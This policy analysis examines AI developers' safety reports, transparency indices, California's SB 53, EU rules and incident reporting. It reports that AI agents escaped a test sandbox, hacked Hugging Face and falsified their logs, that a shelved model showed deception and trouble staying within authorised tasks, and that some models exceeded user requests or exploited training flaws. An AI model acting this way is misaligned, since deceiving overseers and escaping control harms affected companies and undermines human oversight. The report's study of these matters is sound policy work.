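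Most models on Hugging Face are small, and many come from individuals. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tracked the large companies separately since 2023, scoring developers on 100 indicators of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December, reports an average score of 41 out of 100, up from 37 in 2023 but down from 58 in 2024. The top score rose from 54 in 2023 to 85 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, when IBM ranked first. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last in 2025 with 14.

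Changes in method explain part of both the 2024 rise and the 2025 fall in scores. In 2024 the researchers asked developers to submit their own reports, and the companies used them to publish information they had not disclosed before. The eight developers scored in both 2023 and 2024 gained 19 points on average, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*. In 2025 the researchers replaced many indicators and made others stricter, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, so a company could lose points without disclosing less.

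Some companies, however, became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computation and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent. Meta's score fell 29 points and OpenAI's fell 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost 6 or fewer.

The index is a weak guide to testing, because only 14 of its 100 indicators concern a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclosed some evaluation results but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

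### Late and missing reports in 2025

At the White House in July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other developers pledged to publish a safety report for every major public model more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports were to include the results of dangerous-capability tests where it was responsible to publish them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group that included xAI promised to be open about risk assessments and their outcomes. Breaking these pledges carried no penalty, and in 2025 three well-known models came out without a report.

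| Model | What the developer published | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, late March 2025 | A six-page card on April 16 and a longer report in late June | The model was a preview, and a full report would follow its general release |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No safety report | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | A card dated August 20 | None at first, though an adviser said xAI had tested the model |

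Google said on April 2 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that the model's documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Two weeks later, it published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised one detailed technical report per model family, after general release, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals.

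Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that he saw two possible reasons for the missing results. Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or it might have finished testing but adopted a policy of publishing the results later. Outsiders could not tell which had happened, though the difference matters greatly for safety. Google denied breaking its promises. When British lawmakers complained that August, it said that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined the model (Fortune, 2025).

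OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that its reasoning models, such as o3, beat it on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the company's threshold for withholding it. The public therefore could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

xAI did not answer questions about a safety report for Grok 4, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, wondered publicly which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

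xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published after the model's July launch, contained information that buyers might have wanted at the time. It called the model's expert-level biology the "area of highest concern". On a test of virology troubleshooting, Grok 4 answered 60 to 71 percent of the text questions correctly, depending on the version, while human experts scored 22.1 percent. xAI had added filters to block help with biological weapons. If xAI had these results at launch, not publishing them then fits the economists' prediction that firms hold back bad news. But the card covers the versions on sale in August, so xAI may have run some of the tests after release.

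SB 53 would have made these explanations harder to defend. It has no exception for previews, and it defines a frontier model by training computation, so a model isn't exempt for being weaker than another from the same company. An adviser's assurance would not count as a report either. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, all three companies could have kept their results from the public as long as they gave the AI Office the required information.

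The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety tests. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025)). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless" and that some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons.

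These accounts are all based on one investigation with anonymous sources, who blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI. The figure for GPT-4 is plausible, since about seven months passed between the end of its training and its launch.

OpenAI released o3 with a system card five days after the article. A developer can therefore publish its report on time after hurried tests, and Google may have tested thoroughly even though its card was late. A law that requires a report on launch day would have prohibited Google's delay but not the shorter tests that OpenAI's staff described.

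### Flagship reports from 2025 and 2026

In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found the model below the High danger level in all three categories the company tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, which covers a family of models that became generally available in July 2026, begins with the six findings that OpenAI considers most important.

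OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as a meaningful advance in cybersecurity. Two of the models could find security flaws and parts of the code needed to exploit them, but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target on their own. OpenAI also reported that, in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond users' requests more often than GPT-5.5 did. It included this finding in its summary, which suggests that it was not only trying to reassure readers.

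In late 2025, after the EU's duties had begun but before California's had, Google published a document for Gemini 3 that was broader than its six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports that the Gemini 3 document has detailed sections on training data, architecture, sustainability, safety evaluations and the most serious risks.

Anthropic's reporting changed less in kind. The company told California's legislators in 2025 that it already published comprehensive system cards. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed reporting by five frontier developers and rated Anthropic's on Claude 4.5, from autumn 2025, the most detailed. That reporting covered attacks in simulated networks, the model's attempts to exploit flaws in its training tasks, and the model's welfare.

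Meta's card for Llama 4, released in April 2025 before the duties began, was about as short as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety experts criticised it for similar reasons. Mamirov and colleagues found that the Llama 4 card emphasised energy use, model compression, safeguards and further training. By September 2026 Meta's newest models belonged to a different family, Muse, so a comparison with Llama 4 would also reflect the change of product.

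### Grok 4 and Grok 4.6

The contrast is sharpest at xAI (now SpaceXAI), which had no report when it launched Grok 4. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated August 12, has about 40 pages, whereas the Grok 4 card has seven plus references. Twenty-one of the newer card's pages cover coding, office work, engineering, AI research and search. Eleven cover safety, compared with about six in the older card.

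| Subject | Grok 4 (2025) | Grok 4.6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 60%, text questions only | 67.4%, with images |
| Multiple-choice test of hazardous cyber knowledge | 79% | 90.1% |
| Lying under pressure | 43% | 1.9%, with different grading |
| Hijacking by instructions hidden in a task | 2% | Not reported |
| Persuading another AI model to say a codeword | 12% of games | Not reported |
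| Political bias, from 0 (none) to 1 | 0.36 | Not reported |
| Failures on self-harm prompts | No separate result | 0.84% |

The reported rate of lying fell sharply after SpaceXAI changed the scoring so that obvious role-play no longer counts as a lie. Grok 4.5 scored 0.67 percent under the new rules, so by that measure honesty got worse between the two latest models. The card also shows the newer model doing worse than Grok 4.5 on self-harm, flattery and one standard set of attacks on the safeguards. To its credit, SpaceXAI published these results alongside the improvements.

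SpaceXAI did not give the number of self-harm prompts, so readers cannot tell whether the rise in the failure rate from 0.50 percent to 0.84 percent was due to chance. With 1,000 prompts, failures would have risen from five to about eight, which chance could easily produce, but with 100,000 they would have risen from 500 to 840, which would almost certainly be a real change. Five days after publishing the card, the company corrected its results for self-harm, lying and hacking but did not include the old figures in the changelog.

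The Grok 4.6 card leaves out some information that the Grok 4 card included. The Grok 4 card gave the human experts' score on the virology test. Grok 4.6 scored about three times as high as those experts, but its card omits the comparison and concludes that the results indicate "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". The newer card also reports no persuasion test, even though manipulation is one of the four risks that xAI agreed to assess when it signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code. SpaceXAI may have reported such a test to the AI Office without publishing it.

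Companies also disagree about what counts as a risk. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as a danger. SpaceXAI presented the same ability as a strength, in a section called "R&D enablement". It reported that an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying 297 ways to make itself run faster, and that three of its changes are now in use for customers. Both companies could say they had tested their models' skill at AI research, but only OpenAI's readers would learn that the company considered it a hazard.

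Neither Grok card lists the outside evaluators who tested the model's hacking ability or how long they had. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI wrote only that it gave them an unrestricted version and that they confirmed its own findings. It thanked 14 evaluation partners by name, but nearly all of them tested useful skills. A description of outside testing as brief as SpaceXAI's may be enough to satisfy SB 53.

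Better-known evaluators also struggle to check the version that customers will use. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before its April 2026 release but could not verify that the final configuration of the safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A safety report could truthfully list the institute as an external evaluator, which might lead readers to conclude that it had approved the safeguards.

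### Long reports with missing details

Page counts quoted in July 2026 were 319 for the Claude Fable 5 card, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. Anthropic's card was about 12 times as long as Google's, but Anthropic did not necessarily do 12 times as much testing, because one company may describe in a paragraph what another puts in a table, and a single card may cover several models. The Grok 4.6 card is nearly six times as long as its predecessor but has less than twice as many pages on safety.

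Length also makes reports harder to use. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words, or roughly 32 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Some cards had dozens of numerical results and others only a handful. Even when two companies used the same benchmark, they often gave their models different tools or different amounts of thinking time.

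Two larger studies examined what the reports omit. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models search for public information about 50 AI models and vote on whether each of 23 topics was covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. Topics that matter more for safety were worth more points. Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 of 200 possible points for information on deception, 124 on false statements and 116 on child safety.

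Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80 percent in this study, yet xAI came joint last in the transparency index, probably mainly because the two studies' scores cover different things. About a third of the index concerns data, computation and other resources used to build a model, whereas Mamirov and colleagues gave 45 percent of their points to critical risks and safety evaluations. They call their scores "compliance", but they took their legal baseline from Annex IV of the AI Act, which is for high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. A score of 80 percent therefore does not mean that a developer has met 80 percent of its duties.

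In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each result came with the minimum details needed to repeat it, such as the prompt wording and the settings that control the model's output. At least one detail was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. When developers and outsiders had both reported the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of these details and the developers supplied none.

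For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. Most published scores therefore have no independent check. The study relies partly on a volunteer database, so some of the missing details may exist in the original reports. It also covers benchmarks of every kind, so the figures for dangerous capabilities alone might be better or worse.

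### GPT-6.1 Astra

A comparison of published safety reports leaves out models that developers decide not to release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model did not meet its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Little else is known about why OpenAI shelved it.

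The decision shows that tests before release can still stop a launch at a company under strong competitive pressure. It also shows a gap in the disclosure laws, because a developer that doesn't release a model after it fails its tests need not produce California's transparency report or the EU's Model Report. California may receive a confidential summary of the risks if staff use the model internally. The public record therefore over-represents models that passed, much as medical journals once over-represented successful drug trials.

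Jain cited the company's own standards, not a law, as the reason. The threat of a fine under SB 53 may still have made ignoring those standards riskier. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month.

### Whether the laws caused the changes

Reports from Google and xAI became fuller after August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic continued to publish detailed ones. The new duties are one possible cause, but at least three other things changed over the same period.

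The models became more dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI rated o3 below High for every risk it tracked. By 2026, OpenAI had to explain why models that could find and partly exploit security flaws were safe to sell. It would probably have needed a longer report even without legislation.

OpenAI's testers said they had less time because of competition. But competition also encouraged openness, because businesses that compare suppliers want evidence. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceXAI pitched Grok 4.5 in July 2026 more as a tool for coding and office work than as a consumer chatbot. That could explain why half of the Grok 4.6 card consists of benchmarks that a corporate buyer would recognise.

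Grok 4.5 was the company's first model since it went public, and closer scrutiny from its new shareholders gave the company another reason to avoid an embarrassing omission.

The effect of a law should be easiest to see at xAI, because the company had published so little before. The clearest sign is its frontier AI framework. xAI (2025) dated the document December 30, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and stated in the second paragraph that it complied with the act. The law almost certainly influenced that text, although xAI already had a risk framework.

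The law explains the timing of SpaceXAI's model cards less well. The Grok 4 card appeared 18 days after the EU's duties began, but those duties do not require publication and, for models already on the market, do not apply until August 2027. SB 53 had been in force for six months when SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 without a model card, according to the trade press article *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026). The company could have published the required information in another form, and it later produced a card. The more extensive card for Grok 4.6 followed in August. If the law had been the main cause of the improvement, the improvement should have come with the first new model the law covered.

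Developers that signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher on the transparency index than those that did not. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to information about how people may use the models, which has little to do with testing. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign.

Other evidence suggests that the duties have not raised standards uniformly. A third-party review found in July 2026 that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Zhu's study of safety frameworks found no sign that developers had become more open about weakening their commitments after SB 53 took effect.

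The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by independent experts, said in February 2026 that it was too early to judge. That was reasonable, since California's law had begun only a month earlier. No study since then appears to have isolated the laws' effect on AI testing.

It would be difficult to study how the duties affected published safety reports. If reports were as likely to get worse as to get better, all five leading developers would improve by chance only 3 percent of the time, so even a small sample could show a real change. But it could not show the cause, because all five faced the same laws, rivals and technical advances at once. Researchers who study clinical trials can compare companies with universities, which respond differently to the same rule. AI developers usually publish the same report worldwide, so there is no separate group of reports from places without a law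 to use as a comparison.

Researchers could use California's revenue threshold to compare developers just above and just below $500 million, since only those above it must summarise their risk assessments. However, few frontier developers are likely to be close to the threshold, and a company just below it may prepare early because it expects to cross it.

Even a good comparison of published cards would measure disclosure more than testing. To learn whether developers now test more, researchers would need to know which tests each company ran on models from before and after the laws, when those tests began and how long they took. Signatories of the EU's Code must keep such records, but only the AI Office can ask to see them, and there may be few comparable records from before August 2025.

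## Testing and use of models before release

Most of the documents described so far are due when a developer releases a model. By then its staff may have been testing and using the model for months, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that the hacking ability of its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had led it to pause some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. SB 53 did not require a transparency report on Astra until OpenAI released the model the following month.

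A model can do damage before its release if thieves steal it or staff misuse it. A model that helps with AI research could also sabotage safety experiments or corrupt its successor's training data. Developers often run unreleased models with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, especially when testing the limits of a model's capabilities.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents (models that work through a task on their own) left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call this the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public.

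Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it limited the groups to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failure. A company that discloses an incident voluntarily can limit what outsiders investigate.

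Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Shortly before, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had listed Meta among the developers that had disclosed none, and had warned that their silence did not mean nothing had happened. Buyers in Grossman's market could have treated that silence as bad news, but outsiders here could not tell whether a silent company had contained its models, missed an escape or chosen not to mention one.

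### California's reporting threshold

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

| Kind of incident | Does the Hugging Face incident fit? |
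|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | No, the damage was far below $1 billion and nobody was hurt |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | Disputed |

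At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither statement explains why the fourth category did not apply.

Arnold and Llerena offered a possible explanation in July, before the state had given its view. An incident must meet every part of the fourth definition, and each part leaves room for doubt. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to finish their task. METR and Redwood have since found that the agents falsified parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the evidence of deception.

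The law's exclusion for tests is narrower than some reports suggested. According to the text in AGORA, it appears only in the fourth category and covers only tests designed to draw out the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably did not apply, although KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

Arnold and Llerena think the last part, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet, because the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage. But the fourth category requires an incident to demonstrate greater risk, not to cause a catastrophe. Unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control are both on SB 53's list of ways a catastrophe could happen, and this incident involved both. California could reasonably have decided that OpenAI had to report it.

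Shortly before they passed the bill, legislators made the threshold harder to meet by narrowing some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter 72-hour deadline would not affect an incident like this one.

The state would have learned little even from a reportable incident. A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and a note on whether it involved internal use. The public cannot obtain the report under California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents.

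Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or how much risk an incident reveals, until they have investigated the incident. A law should therefore not make those findings a condition of reporting. Arnold and Llerena would require a brief report on anything likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or a failure of safeguards. They would require a detailed report only for the most serious incidents.

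A wider reporting duty could discourage testing, since a developer that runs fewer dangerous tests will have fewer incidents to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that finding problems does not harm them. This would work for near misses inside a company, but it could hardly hide an incident that another company had already announced.

Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which it said was designed to be updated as threats change. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

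### Investigations in the United States and Europe

Prosecutors could act without SB 53's reporting threshold. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. None of their states has a law like SB 53. They wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked the company to preserve 11 kinds of records, including those on earlier incidents, test procedures and staff concerns about safeguards, and demanded that it protect whistleblowers. Alabama followed with a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

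The letter also told OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that the tests would be run safely. This demand is understandable after a test had harmed another company, but developers also use such tests to learn whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the EU's Code of Practice requires them. A developer that obeyed the attorneys general for long would have to delay its next model or release it without that knowledge. A rule on how securely developers must run dangerous tests would address the same hazard and restrict testing less.

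California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation by early September. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that he wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. The state can use a subpoena to obtain test records that SB 53 does not require a developer to publish or send to it, but a subpoena usually comes after something has gone wrong.

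In November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the incident, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services' view of the reporting threshold does not settle the case, because OpenAI could have lacked adequate safeguards whether or not it had to report the incident.

Outside the three states with frontier AI laws, American companies have few duties to disclose what they find in tests. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. A company may have no clear duty to tell the public about alarming behaviour it discovers in a test if there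 is no leak and no effect on investors or consumers.

In Europe, the dispute is over whether the law covers such tests. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

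Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. The exemption fits the unreleased OpenAI model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol became generally available the same month. The Commission could also argue that a test stops being internal research once it reaches another company's computers, but OpenAI could reply that it never meant to test anything in the real world.

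If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules would give the AI Office the results of pre-release tests in the Model Report, but no power to act against a developer that ran those tests carelessly.

### The case against release-day reports

A report due on release day is convenient because developers already test their models and write system cards then. But a launch is complicated and rivals are close behind, so staff are under great pressure to finish anything that could delay it, even if they do it badly. The testers who complained in 2025 that OpenAI had given them days instead of months were working under this kind of pressure. Another requirement tied to the launch could take up time without improving the tests.

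A release-day deadline also implies that the danger starts on release day. Managers who organise their safety work around that date may neglect the model's internal use, where most of the risk may arise. The deadline also gives developers a reason not to release a model. A developer that can profit from using a model internally, for example to speed up its own research, can avoid the publicity and paperwork by not releasing it.

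The main alternative is a report every three months on all the models a developer is using. It would include any unreleased model that is clearly more capable than the public ones and has been in internal use for longer than a set period. A developer could publish the details a few months late to protect its launch plans. Arnold and Llerena favour regular reports and cite METR's argument that they save time and remove the incentive to rush assessments before a launch.

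Regular reports may come too late. If a developer reports every 90 days and its staff can start using a new model at any point in that period, the average wait for the next report is 45 days. An accident 30 days after they start would come before the report two-thirds of the time. If the developer could also delay each report by two months, the accident would always come before the report.

Supporters of quarterly reports treat results from the last model as evidence about the next, which is reasonable if models improve gradually and safeguards are somewhat stronger than the current model requires. A developer's safeguards should therefore be strong enough for any model it might plausibly train in the next six months or so. If AI sped up AI research, models could improve too quickly for that margin to be enough, and reports would have to be more frequent.

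Requiring a report before any internal use would avoid the delay, but the reports would be even more rushed, and companies would strongly resist revealing unreleased models. It would also be hard to define when the duty begins, because developers keep retraining and redeploying the models their staff use. Regular reporting separate from releases may be too difficult to establish. If so, a rushed report at launch would still be better than none.

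*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that developers share certain facts with governments or the public before they start to train a frontier model. These include the training dates, the computation they will use, the abilities they expect the model to have, and how they will monitor it during training. Developers would also state who will test the model and how many weeks the testers will have.

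Before a model exists, its developer can commit to a plan for testing it. Like an entry in a register of clinical trials, the plan would let outsiders check later whether the testers got the time they were promised. Belfield expects the burden to be small, since companies already plan expensive training runs in detail. Some details, such as training dates, could reveal a launch date to competitors, so developers might share those only with governments.

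A duty to report incidents, with a low threshold, would complement both kinds of report. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May and could have mentioned it in a quarterly report at the end of June, but the state would have learned of it sooner under a duty to report within 15 days.

### What developers report about internal use

SB 53 already requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule if they inform the office in writing. Their published frameworks must also describe how they manage this risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how they review safeguards before extensive internal use.

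The law does not specify what an assessment must cover or what the summary must contain. A developer whose framework promises only occasional assessments may have little to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only when it assesses a risk, and the assessment has no minimum standard, the company has an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously. Companies respond the same way in Polinsky and Shavell's model, but under this law only a regulator would see a bad result, which should weaken the incentive.

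Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need may read these confidential summaries. SB 53 expressly lets the state send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that handled the bill, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

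*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 entries for such a report, in four groups, and considers why developers might resist each group.

| Group | Proposed entries | Likely objections |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; scores on benchmarks relevant to automating AI research; share of the computation for running models internally that goes to these models; how their abilities differ from those of public models, for example in hacking | Reveals research strategy; may prompt rivals to speed up; some benchmarks are costly to run |
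| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how | Reveals working methods; may attract criticism if humans supervise little |
| Safeguards | Protections in place; how the developer has tried to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment and for how easily staff can monitor the model | May help attackers; may expose weak protection |
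| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; worrying behaviour the developer watches for, and its planned response; how it reviews its practices; who has access | May expose poor management; may discourage self-criticism |

The entries on usage would add the most to what California now requires. If a model writes much of the code that trains its successor, a regulator needs to know how much of that code a person has checked. A developer could describe its safeguards at length without giving that figure. The EU's Model Report must describe how the developer has used a model, including to develop or oversee other models, but the Code does not require this figure.

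Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to complete the whole form should start with four entries: the behaviour it watches for and its planned response, the gap between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of training changes that experts review. The company would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

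The proposal would have helped only partly with the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had completed the form in June, California might have learned that the company's strongest internal model was better at hacking than any public model, and how OpenAI had tested its safeguards. But the form has no entry for past incidents, although Charnock and colleagues say in their discussion that this information would be useful. Their definition of internal deployment covers models that do sensitive work, such as research or running evaluations. A model that was only being tested might not count as deployed, so the form should cover dangerous tests explicitly.

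They also acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify a report on models that only the developer can use. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can compare their published frameworks with later events. That seems optimistic for a confidential report, since few people could notice an omission. Outside access is a better check. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In another project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

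### Keeping the strongest models internal

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

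OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe. The Hugging Face incident is consistent with that last point, since one of the models responsible had never been released.

If a developer kept its strongest model internal, a duty tied to release would not require it to report on that model, just as OpenAI did not have to report on GPT-6.1 Astra after shelving it. The AI Office might learn something from the plans described in reports on the company's weaker models, and California might learn something from the confidential summaries. The public could read hundreds of pages about the models on sale without learning how far they lagged behind the internal ones.

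## United States federal policy: disclosure standards and government testing

Congress has passed no law on how developers must test or document their most capable AI models. The federal government has relied instead on voluntary agreements, executive orders and existing powers. It can test models before release, sometimes in versions without the usual safeguards, but it publishes little about the results. By contrast, California requires developers to publish reports, but no state agency tests their models.

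### A national disclosure standard

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that challenged state AI laws. It gave one task to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. FCC chair Brendan Carr described the task as deciding "whether to adopt a Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws (quoted in Radio Ink, *FCC Chair Praises Trump Order On National AI Standards*). The next day, Carr said the FCC would start proceedings (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*).

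No federal standard appears to have followed. The FCC's authority was already in dispute because it had asked about state AI laws in a separate inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued in that inquiry that Congress never gave the agency power to override such laws. State attorneys general also objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*, and Colorado's Philip Weiser threatened to sue over the December order.

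A national standard could have reduced disclosure. If it had required only basic facts, like those on Perault's proposed fact sheet, and had overridden SB 53, large developers would no longer have had to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

The government can also ask for documentation as a customer. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies that buy large language models to obtain, at a minimum, an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to give feedback. The purpose was to check that models met the administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An agency can refuse to buy an undocumented model, so this request has more force than a voluntary label. But a seller can supply a card without testing whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

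### Tests at the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in spring 2026. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models never released to the public.

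Developers often give the center a version of a model with weakened safeguards, so that staff can look for knowledge of biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and behaviour that would be hard to control. The model in the earlier example gave usable help with 70 percent of dangerous requests before its safeguards were added and 1 percent afterwards, so an outsider testing the public version would see only the 1 percent.

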